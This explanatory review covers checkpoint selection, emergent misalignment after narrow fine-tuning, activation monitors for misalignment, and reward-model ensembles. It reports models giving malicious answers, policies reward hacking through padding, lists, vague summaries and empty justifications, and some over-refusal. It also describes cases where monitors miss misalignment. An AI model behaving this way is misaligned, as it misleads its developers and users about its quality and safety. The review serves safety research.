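| Model and what the researchers varied | Pass@1 after fine-tuning | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, number of examples and epochs | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B, number of examples and epochs | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, choice of training examples | 0.69 | Not applicable | 0.94 |
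| Mistral NeMo 12B, choice of training examples | 0.70 | Not applicable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss, an in-distribution measure, is therefore part of the remedy. Overconfidence may do little harm to a model's single best answer, but it leaves less probability for the alternatives that the model needs to explore during reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues advise developers to discard models that have both a lower score and a higher loss than another candidate, then rank the rest by Pass@k. Developers can't use loss to compare models trained on different datasets, because a model usually has a lower loss on held-out data that resemble its own training set.

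*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports 16 epochs for the final fine-tuned models but only two for the models that went on to reinforcement learning. For the latter, OpenAI chose learning rates that gave low losses on both held-out demonstrations and held-out pretraining text.

Kang and colleagues' evidence is limited. Each row of the table is based on 10 to 17 fine-tuned models, and all the tasks are mathematical. They left a third model, Qwen3-4B, out of the comparison because its final scores varied little with most kinds of fine-tuning, even when its earlier scores had risen a lot.

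Choosing too early can cause the same trouble before fine-tuning begins. Let $M$ be a pretrained model and $F_h(M)$ the result of fine-tuning it with settings $h$. Developers often keep the model that maximizes a current score $s_{\text{pre}}(M)$, when they want the one that maximizes

$$\max_h \; s_{\text{post}}\big(F_h(M)\big).$$

In *Pre-Training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) found that the learning rate schedule that gives the best pretrained model can differ from the one that gives the best fine-tuned model. Among their 8-billion-parameter models, the one pretrained at a constant rate had a validation loss 0.127 nats higher than the best decaying schedule and a benchmark average 0.8 points below the best. After fine-tuning, it scored 1.1 points higher than any of the others. With 1-billion-parameter models, the final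 advantage was only 0.3 points. Held-out loss predicted later success in the experiments by Kang and colleagues, but here the model with the highest loss did best, so a low loss doesn't always indicate better results in the next stage.

### Behaviour that the scores leave out

These experiments mostly measure task quality, by correct answers or a judge's grades, and don't compare how often different checkpoints refuse harmful requests or tell the truth in unfamiliar situations. Reward model scores come closer to measuring alignment, but they depend on what annotators were asked to prefer. OpenAI's annotators put helpfulness first when they compared responses for training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Where these aims conflicted, choosing fine-tuned models by reward model score could favour helpfulness over truthfulness or harmlessness.

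The LIMA model shows that good general responses don't guarantee safe ones. Zhou and colleagues graded 45% of its responses to 20 unfamiliar kinds of prompt as excellent, close to the 50% for an ordinary sample. But it responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent, and did worse when the intent was implicit. Only 13 of its 1,000 training examples concerned harmful requests. The researchers report these results only for the selected checkpoint, so we can't tell whether a checkpoint from another epoch would have been safer.

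Models with almost equal task scores can also differ in how well they follow other instructions. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each of their four datasets with two optimizers, the standard AdamW and the newer Muon. Average grades on the trained tasks differed by only 0.015, but the Muon models scored higher on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, for all four datasets, by an average of 0.09. In a separate pair of eight-epoch runs, a constant learning rate gave a slightly lower validation loss than a decaying one (0.13 against 0.14) but much lower IFEval accuracy (0.15 against 0.39). A developer who chose by loss alone would have kept the model that was much worse at following instructions, though this is only one pair of runs.

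IFEval measures the ability to follow instructions, and a model that scores well may follow harmful ones too. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour more broadly, as in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task leads to misbehaviour on unrelated prompts.

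## Misalignment that task validation does not show

Researchers can test directly whether candidates with similar task scores differ in alignment by measuring task performance and alignment at every checkpoint of a fine-tuning run. The clearest such experiments use emergent misalignment, because a single short run can change alignment substantially.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with responses that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues found the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

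### Task skill and alignment in the same run

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, nearly always with two random seeds. Each run made one pass over 5,400 examples, which took about 40 steps.

To measure alignment, Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power, for example "To avoid being shut down, I'm willing to". Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The alignment gap is the average score after training on secure code minus the average after training on insecure code. This comparison controls for any harm caused by fine-tuning on code in general.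 They call a model misaligned if the gap is positive and statistically significant.

Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both seeds. Three more did with one seed, and seven did with neither. GPT-4o also became misaligned. On eight questions from the original study, 7.5% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code.

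For the open models, Schreiber and Goldstein also measured task skill on held-out requests like those in training. If $S$ is the average security of the code a model writes, which falls as the model learns the insecure examples, then

$$\text{task progress} = 100 \times \frac{S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{now}}}{S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{end}}}.$$

In each misaligned run, they looked for the last "safe" checkpoint, meaning the last one without a significant alignment gap. (They report saving checkpoints every five steps, although the safe steps they list for these runs are all multiples of four.)

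| Model | Seed | Last safe step | Task progress at that step | Alignment gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93.3% | 3.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100.0% | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 98.5% | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 96.6% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75.1% | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100.0% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87.2% | 2.06 |

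On average, the models had made 93% of their task progress by the last safe checkpoint, so they gained most of their skill before becoming misaligned.

### Which checkpoint a task score would select

In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the alignment gap stayed near zero until step 8, when task progress was 93.3%. It then rose sharply to 3.06 points at the end of the run, where task progress is 100% by definition. Schreiber and Goldstein measured these values but did not test what a developer would have kept if they had looked only at task scores.

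It is fairly safe to infer that a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest task score would keep a misaligned one. The final checkpoint has a higher task score than the one from step 8, so the developer would not keep step 8. Another late checkpoint might have scored higher still, but every checkpoint after step 8 was misaligned. The developer would avoid misalignment only if a checkpoint from before step 8 had the best task score, which is unlikely after so little training.

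With the other seed, task progress was already 100.0% at step 8, so task scores could not distinguish that checkpoint from the final one. A developer who kept the last checkpoint by default would have released a badly misaligned model. The same model and data therefore illustrated the stronger version of the worry with one seed and the weaker version with the other. In five of the seven runs, the final checkpoint had a higher task score than the last safe one, and in the other two they tied. Some of the leads are only 1.5 or 3.4 points, which could easily be noise.

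The choice of learning rate can have the same effect. OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o again at 0.03 times the default learning rate. The alignment gap fell by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. A developer who compared only task scores would presumably have chosen the default rate, which scored about 2% higher. The researchers tried only one reduced rate, so a better one may exist.

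These runs are an extreme case because the training data were deliberately flawed. A developer who knew that would not treat skill at writing insecure code as a reason to release a model. The results matter more for developers who haven't noticed the flaws in their data. Held-out examples from the same source contain the same flaws, so a model scores higher on validation by reproducing them.

### Truthfulness and medical advice

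A checkpoint that passes one alignment test can fail another. Schreiber and Goldstein also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods. Truthfulness fell significantly in 13 runs, and in 11 of them stopping early avoided the fall while keeping an average of 99% of task progress. Of the 15 runs with a problem on either TruthfulQA or the 240 sentences, only 5 had problems on both. In the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run listed above, the 240 sentences showed no significant problem until after step 36, but truthfulness was significantly worse at every checkpoint after step 3. A developer who chose the step-36 checkpoint for its score on the sentences would therefore have kept a less truthful model.

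Stopping early worked much less well when Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and none had a safe checkpoint after 90% of its progress, which the researchers measured here by training loss. On average, the last safe checkpoint came at 38.6%. They also report that early stopping helped in 67% of cases on medical data, but this figure covers only truthfulness and means that 4 of 6 models had a truthful checkpoint with at least 90% of the progress. A seventh model had no safe checkpoint, and counting it lowers the figure to 57%.

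Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the subject matter explains the difference. Reckless medical advice is closely related to the test's questions about harm and safety, so a model that learns to give it is very likely to do worse on the test.

### How safe the safe checkpoints are

A gap that isn't statistically significant can still be large. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base finished one run with a gap of 1.34 points, which did not count as misalignment because the scores varied so much (p = 0.205). Qwen3-235B finished with a smaller gap, 1.02 points, which did count. Some of the "safe" checkpoints may therefore have misalignment that the test couldn't detect.

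The researchers also used the same 240 sentences to find the safe checkpoints and to show that they were safe. This may make the checkpoints look safer than they are, because choosing and testing on the same items can produce the optimistic bias that Chang and colleagues measured.

Two seeds are too few to say when a model is likely to become misaligned. Qwen3-235B was safe until step 24 with one seed but only until step 12 with the other, so a developer who found a good stopping point in one run could not reuse it in the next.

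Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the early-stopped models under distribution shift, using system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message) that encouraged bad behaviour, for instance by telling the model to be evil. The most worrying result was that the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, close to the 52% to 53% for the fully trained model and far above the 21% to 27% for the one trained on secure code. Stopping early seems to have hidden this model's misalignment without preventing it, which is a clear case of brittle alignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 did better: under the "evil" prompt, its early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% after secure code and 74% after full training on insecure code.

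### When lower loss means more misalignment

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, are less optimistic about finding a checkpoint that has learned the task and stayed aligned. Across several models and datasets, they found that models with lower loss on the narrow task were usually more misaligned. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with many learning rate schedules, hoping that one would produce a better-aligned model with low loss.

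Most of the alignment advantage that some schedules appeared to have at lower loss came from testing on too few questions. On a set of 24 questions, one run scored 16 to 17 points out of 100 higher for alignment than another, despite having a lower loss. On sets of 200 or more questions, the largest such lead was between 1.5 and 4.1 points. Developers who search many candidates with a short alignment test can expect to find runs that seem to combine lower loss with better alignment, but lose that advantage on a longer test.

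The two papers disagree less than they seem to. A model's score for insecure code can level off while its loss is still falling, so a checkpoint may look finished by its score but not by its loss. Financial advice is also more closely related to questions about harm than code is, and Schreiber and Goldstein found no late safe checkpoints with medical advice either. In such cases, selecting for low loss selects for misalignment, and there may be no better-aligned candidate with the same loss. Developers would then have to accept a weaker fit to the data or change the data.

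Measures meant to prevent misalignment can also fail with longer training. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that restricting changes to certain internal features during fine-tuning works well for one epoch, but that misalignment eventually returns if training continues. In reinforcement learning experiments that rewarded incorrect answers, Wang and colleagues also found that misalignment grew as training went on. Nearly all of these models eventually reached the maximum reward, so the reward could not be used to detect the misalignment.

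StrongREJECT, a standard safety benchmark that measures whether models refuse harmful requests, may not reveal the problem either. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, GPT-4o refused 98.1% of these requests after training on insecure code and 99.0% after training on secure code, although the insecure-code model's answers to ordinary questions had become much worse. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also found no strong sign of misalignment on this benchmark. Emergent misalignment mostly shows up as harmful answers to harmless questions, so developers who add only a refusal test to their task scores could easily miss it.

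### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Most developers fine-tune on harmless data, which can still weaken a model's refusals. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings often cause the damage. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two sets of ordinary instructions and varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and number of batches combined into each update. The table compares their standard settings with the best ones they found. Usefulness is scored from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions. A response to a harmful request counts as unsafe if it contains no standard refusal phrase.

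| Training data | Settings | Usefulness | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Standard | 4.46 | 15.96% |
| Dolly | Best | 4.89 | 4.62% |
| Alpaca | Standard | 4.98 | 18.46% |
| Alpaca | Best | 4.67 | 8.08% |

Choosing by usefulness would have selected the safer model on Dolly, where the safer model was also the more useful one, but on Alpaca it would have selected the model with more than twice as many unsafe responses. The safety improvement was smaller on unfamiliar inputs. Against a set of jailbreak prompts, the safer Dolly model still failed 48.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the standard one. Its score on complicated but harmless requests fell from 80.5 to 74.8, which suggests some of the gain in safety came from refusing too much.

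More training doesn't always make a model less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models for five epochs on mathematics, science and reading questions, and measured accuracy and harmful responses after each epoch. Accuracy was generally highest after the last epoch, so they expect practitioners to use that checkpoint. Harmful responses generally increased in the first two epochs and then declined. In both 8-billion-parameter models, harmful responses ended close to where they started, and only the smallest model was more harmful on average. In these runs, choosing by task accuracy would usually have avoided the most harmful checkpoints.

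When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned on general instructions, by contrast, the share of unsafe requests that their models fulfilled either kept rising over five epochs or stayed at its new, higher level. The two studies used different data and different main judges, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues show that the judge can change the conclusion. Some of their models, trained on questions that required a single letter or word as an answer, responded to harmful requests in the same way. Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

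### Signals from inside the model

Testing behaviour at every checkpoint is expensive, so some researchers look for warning signs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, use seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Their method works as follows:

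1. Before fine-tuning, give the model instructions that express a trait and others that contradict it. The difference between the average activations in the two cases, rescaled to length one, is the trait's direction $d_t$.
2. At checkpoint $k$, run 115 neutral prompts and average the activations to get $\bar{h}^{(k)}$. The model's drift along trait $t$ since the start of training is

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar{h}^{(k)} - \bar{h}^{(0)}\big)\cdot d_t.$$

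3. Use earlier fine-tuning runs, in which the rate of misaligned answers is known, to learn how to predict that rate from the seven drifts. Flag a checkpoint if the prediction exceeds 6%.

Nghiem and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets that they had not used to build the predictor. The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). A monitor that used only training loss missed 102 dangerous checkpoints (47.0%) and wrongly flagged 40 safe ones. This is consistent with the link Zhang and colleagues found between loss and misalignment, because they compared runs on the same data. A loss that indicates misalignment on one dataset may not indicate it on another.

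The monitor's accuracy depended on which traits it used. With seven directions unrelated to alignment, such as humour and formality, it missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints. In another experiment, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Even training on sensible answers sometimes caused considerable drift, but the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones.

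The monitor rarely gives advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged 16 at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test, four earlier and four later. It is therefore more useful for deciding which checkpoints to test thoroughly than for predicting danger. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature, associated with toxic characters, that sometimes revealed a problem before their behavioural tests did, but they saw this as they increased the share of bad training data, not as a single run progressed. Simpler signals look less promising. Rao and colleagues found no consistent relation between behaviour and the size of the training updates or sudden changes in their direction, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment.

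A monitor also needs recalibration when the training setup changes. The version that had missed only 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints missed all of them when applied without adjustment to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After recalibration on that model's own runs, it still missed 16.4%. Even with recalibration, it could not reliably detect misalignment in models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, so developers who start from someone else's fine-tuned model would need to check its behaviour first.

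## Reward models with equal accuracy, and ensembles of them

The inputs to a fine-tuned model may shift after release, but the inputs to a reward model shift as soon as developers start using it to train a policy. Developers validate the reward model by preference accuracy, the share of stored response pairs that it ranks as the annotators did. They then use it to score new responses from a policy that is being trained to raise those scores. As training continues, the policy's responses move away from the stored ones and towards those that the reward model overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore treats accuracy on existing labels as only half of what matters, the other half being reliability on the responses that the policy produces as it is optimized.

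Best-of-n sampling causes a milder shift of the same kind, because the reward model is more likely to overrate the highest-scoring of 64 responses than an average one.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much equally accurate reward models differ under this shift. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes. The pretraining seed determined the starting weights and the sample of web text. They fine-tuned each pretrained model with five more seeds, giving 25 reward models for every task and size. From each fine-tuning run, they kept the checkpoint that did best on the validation set, so these are all models the usual procedure would select.

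Two of the tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between an assistant's replies. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs, with the standard deviation across the 25 models, and how often two models picked the same response from a set of 16.

| Task | Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Same pick, same pretraining seed | Same pick, different pretraining seeds |
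|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Helpfulness | 220 million | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Helpfulness | 770 million | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Helpfulness | 3 billion | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time at every size. Their agreement rose slightly with size on helpfulness, but on summaries it was lower at the two larger sizes than at the smallest. Larger models were more accurate, but those that shared a pretraining seed agreed with each other less than smaller models that shared one.

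Some of this disagreement is harmless, because 16 responses from one policy often include several that are about equally good. Scoring the winner with other reward models is more informative. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 for a single summary to 2.88 for the winner. Models with the same pretraining seed gave the winners an average of 2.63, and models with other pretraining seeds gave them 2.35. Judged by the models with other pretraining seeds, the improvement was only about three-quarters as large as the picking model's scores suggested. For the smallest models it was about 80% as large, so the problem did not shrink with model size.

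We would expect the picking model to score its own choices somewhat too high, for the same reason that a checkpoint looks too good on the questions used to choose it. But that doesn't explain why models with the same pretraining seed, which took no part in the choice, also scored the winners higher than models with different seeds did. The models that share a seed must also share some of the picking model's errors.

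Agreement between pairs of reward models fell further as reinforcement learning went on, especially when β was small and the two models had different pretraining seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this by drawing five summaries per prompt from the policy every 2,000 steps and comparing how the two models ranked them.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

An obvious response is to keep several reward models and combine their scores, which makes them an ensemble. One technical problem comes first. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the reward models

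$$r(x,y) \quad\text{and}\quad r(x,y) + C(x)$$

have exactly the same loss, whatever value $C(x)$ takes for each prompt. The preference data leave this constant undetermined, and two training runs can settle on different values.

Suppose model 1 scores response P at 1 and response Q at 0, while model 2 scores P at −1 and Q at 0.5. A cautious developer who goes by the lower of the two scores gets −1 for P and 0 for Q, and chooses Q. Adding 5 to both of model 2's scores changes none of its predictions about preferences, but the lower scores become 1 for P and 0 for Q, so the developer chooses P. Averaging avoids this problem because the constant raises the average for P and Q equally, whereas it can change their minimum, median or standard deviation by different amounts.

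Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant by adding a small penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r) + \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))^2\big],$$

with $\eta = 0.01$. The penalty pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero, so every member of the ensemble centres its scores in the same place.

### Four ways to combine scores

Let $r_1, \dots, r_m$ be the members' scores for one response. The simplest ensemble uses their mean. A second rule uses the median, which isn't affected by how extreme an outlying score is. A third subtracts the standard deviation from the mean, which penalizes disagreement. The most cautious rule takes the minimum. The table applies all four rules to invented scores from five members for three responses, of which the first is good and the other two are bad.

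| | Sound answer | Off-topic answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Member 2 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.9 |
| Member 3 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| Member 4 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| Member 5 | 1.1 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Median | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.86 | −1.25 | 1.66 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 |

Member 1 badly overrates the off-topic answer, and a developer who had only that model would choose that answer. The other members don't share the error, so all four rules rank the off-topic answer below the sound one. The mean is the least safe of the four rules. If member 1 had scored the off-topic answer at 8, that answer's mean score would have been 1.1, enough to beat the sound answer, while the other three rules would still have ranked it below the sound answer.

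Every rule fails on the padded answer because all five members overrate it. Their scores for it are also exactly as close together as their scores for the sound answer, so penalizing disagreement doesn't help.

### Why pretraining seeds help more than fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models that differed in pretraining seed with ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning seed. They scored the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. When the ensembles averaged the scores of 3-billion-parameter models, the pretraining-seed ensemble's top choice from 64 summaries beat the original policy's summary 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the fine-tuning-seed ensemble's choice and 85.3% for a single reward model's. For helpfulness, with 32 responses to choose from, the figures were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%.

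The gap was wider in reinforcement learning with small reward models. The table shows the larger model's average score for policies trained on helpfulness with 220-million-parameter reward models and the mean rule.

| β | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

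When the penalty β is large, the three policies hardly differ. As β falls, the single model's policy gets much worse, and eventually the policy trained with fine-tuning seeds does too. Errors matter more when β is small because, in the exact solution of the reinforcement learning objective, overrating a response by $\delta$ multiplies its probability, before normalization, by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For an error of 0.2, that factor is about 7 when β is 0.1 and about 3,000 when β is 0.025.

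The benefit of averaging depends on how far the members' errors are correlated. If each of $m$ members has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$, the variance of the mean error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{m-1}{m}\,\rho\right).$$

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from this standard formula. Five members with unrelated errors cut the variance to 20% of a single member's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five members cut it only to 60%, and adding more cannot bring it below 50%. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives a similar limit on accuracy. If one member is right 84% of the time, five members with unrelated errors are right 98.7% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, that falls to 90.2%, and adding more members cannot raise it above about 92%.

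Ensemble members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model inherit the same errors, which makes their errors more correlated. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that this inheritance can be strong. They trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, two families of open models, on identical preference data with identical settings. Each model then scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Gemma-based model ranked words about relationships higher, and the Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement higher. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. On another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap, but a reward model based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from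 both.

These are one-word answers, and two model families differ in far more than their random seed. Still, the result suggests that developers could get a varied ensemble by building its members on public models from different families. This would be cheaper than pretraining a model five times, which few developers can afford.

### Errors that every member shares

Even the pretraining-seed ensembles did not stop reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward to score highly without doing what developers want. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the trained policies' outputs had moved far from the preference data, and found five:

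- On helpfulness, about half of the outputs became lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary copied from the post also doubled.
- On the third task, in which the reward measured whether a news article supported its summary, the summaries became much shorter.
- Those summaries also left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

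The ensemble showed all five changes, and so did its members, except that only three of the five members showed the change in lists. The researchers ran this check on ensembles with different pretraining seeds. There is little reason to expect that ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, which are less varied, would have done better. On the news task, where every model rewarded short and vague summaries, ensembles of either kind were little better than a single model.

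Some of these failures look like structural conflict in the data. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, so any model that fits their choices will learn to reward both, and the policy then produces summaries that are much longer and copy much more than any the annotators saw. The lists are harder to explain this way, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the data but underestimate it far from that boundary. The policy can move to regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The five pretrained models also used the same architecture and source of web text, which probably made shared errors more likely.

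Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the members' scores can reveal an error common to all of them. Write member $j$'s score as $r_j = q + e_j$, where $q$ is the response's true quality and $e_j$ is the member's error. (Constants for each prompt don't affect the argument.) Now choose any function $h$ of the prompt and response, and set

$$q' = q + h, \qquad e'_j = e_j - h \quad \text{for every } j.$$

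Every score stays the same, since $q' + e'_j = q + e_j$. Suppose all five members score long answers one point higher than short ones. The scores would be identical whether long answers really are one point better or all five members have the same bias. Only evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a human judgement or a known correct answer, can show which is true.

### A more optimistic result

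Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" standard to label the preference pairs and later to grade the policies. On these labels they trained ensembles of five smaller reward models, with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

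In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, there was no overoptimization when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum, or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The plain mean did overoptimize when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved final quality over an average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance-penalized mean also needed a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization, but β = 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which made the final policy noticeably worse. Ensembles of four or five reward models gave most of the benefit.

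Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 responses, which corresponds to a KL divergence of up to 8.4 nats, compared with 3.2 for the 64 responses that Eisenstein and colleagues used. Weaker optimization therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two studies, at least for best-of-n sampling. The definition of true quality probably matters more. Coste and colleagues defined a good response as one that the gold model scored highly. If the gold model rewarded lists or padding, a policy that learned to produce them would have counted as improving. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences and then examined the outputs themselves.

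They repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a Google model that had not seen the preference data, and again found reward hacking, more than the larger reward model had shown. A judge trained on the same preference data as the reward model it evaluates can share that model's errors and so fail to detect them.

The two studies also involve different kinds of error. Flipped labels are random, so they don't lead all five members to the same error, as a human taste for longer summaries does. Small models trained on noisy labels tend to make erratic errors, which cautious rules handle well. This may also explain why the two studies favour different rules. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean performed best or nearly best in most settings, and that cautious rules did slightly better only for smaller models on Reddit summaries.

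### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that a policy trained on the mean of $n$ independently drawn reward models approaches the policy the true reward would produce, and that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof assumes that the reward models are right on average for every prompt and response. If they all favour long answers, adding more models only brings the policy closer to the one a reward with that bias would produce. The researchers leave systematic bias to future work.

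*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) strengthens the KL penalty on responses whose scores vary most between reward models, so that the policy moves less towards uncertain rewards. In a toy problem with three possible responses, ordinary training left the policy worse than it started in 39% of trials, compared with 0.15% for this method. But the theory behind the method assumes that errors on different responses are independent and average zero, which excludes biases that the reward models share, such as scoring lists too highly.

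To measure the variation, they trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs and found that the models' scores for the same response differed widely. The gap between preferred and rejected responses also varied, so undetermined constants did not explain all of the variation. The ten models were not fully separate, since each was an output layer on the same frozen network. Some of the variation could also be a difference in scale, because doubling every score does not change how responses are ranked.

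Disagreement between reward models predicts lower quality for some responses but barely does so for others. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained two reward models with different seeds on labels from a larger reward model, which they also used to measure quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from a policy they had trained to produce disagreement. A penalty on disagreement may therefore add mostly noise early in training, when the outputs are still ordinary.

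Bukharin and colleagues used this policy to search for weaknesses, in the form of responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored badly. The search succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models. Some of the responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. After the researchers added such responses to the training data as rejected examples, reinforcement learning could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. The search will miss errors that both models share, because it needs at least one of them to score the response correctly.

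Using different model families doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it when four language models from different families judged its answers correct. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, because the policy learned to write empty justifications that most of the four accepted. The evaluators were prompted language models, not trained reward models, and one was the policy itself. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the four judgements. Taking the minimum might have worked better, since not all the evaluators accepted the bad answers, but they did not test it.

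A small amount of outside evidence helped far more. When the policy was its own only evaluator, Rentschler and Roberts prevented the collapse by including the correct answer in 1% of the evaluation prompts, with only a slight loss of accuracy.

No rule for combining judges has clearly beaten the others. Afrin and Shihab tested six rules, one of which was to use the best single judge, on 120 school mathematics problems with 32 attempted solutions each. The mean of five judges picked a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems, and the best single judge did so for 7.5%. The other rules ranged from 9.2% to 10.8%, and none was clearly better than the mean. About 37% of the problems had a correct solution among the 32, so every rule failed on most of the problems it could have got right. The test was small and the model that wrote the solutions was very weak, so the rules could differ more in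 other settings.

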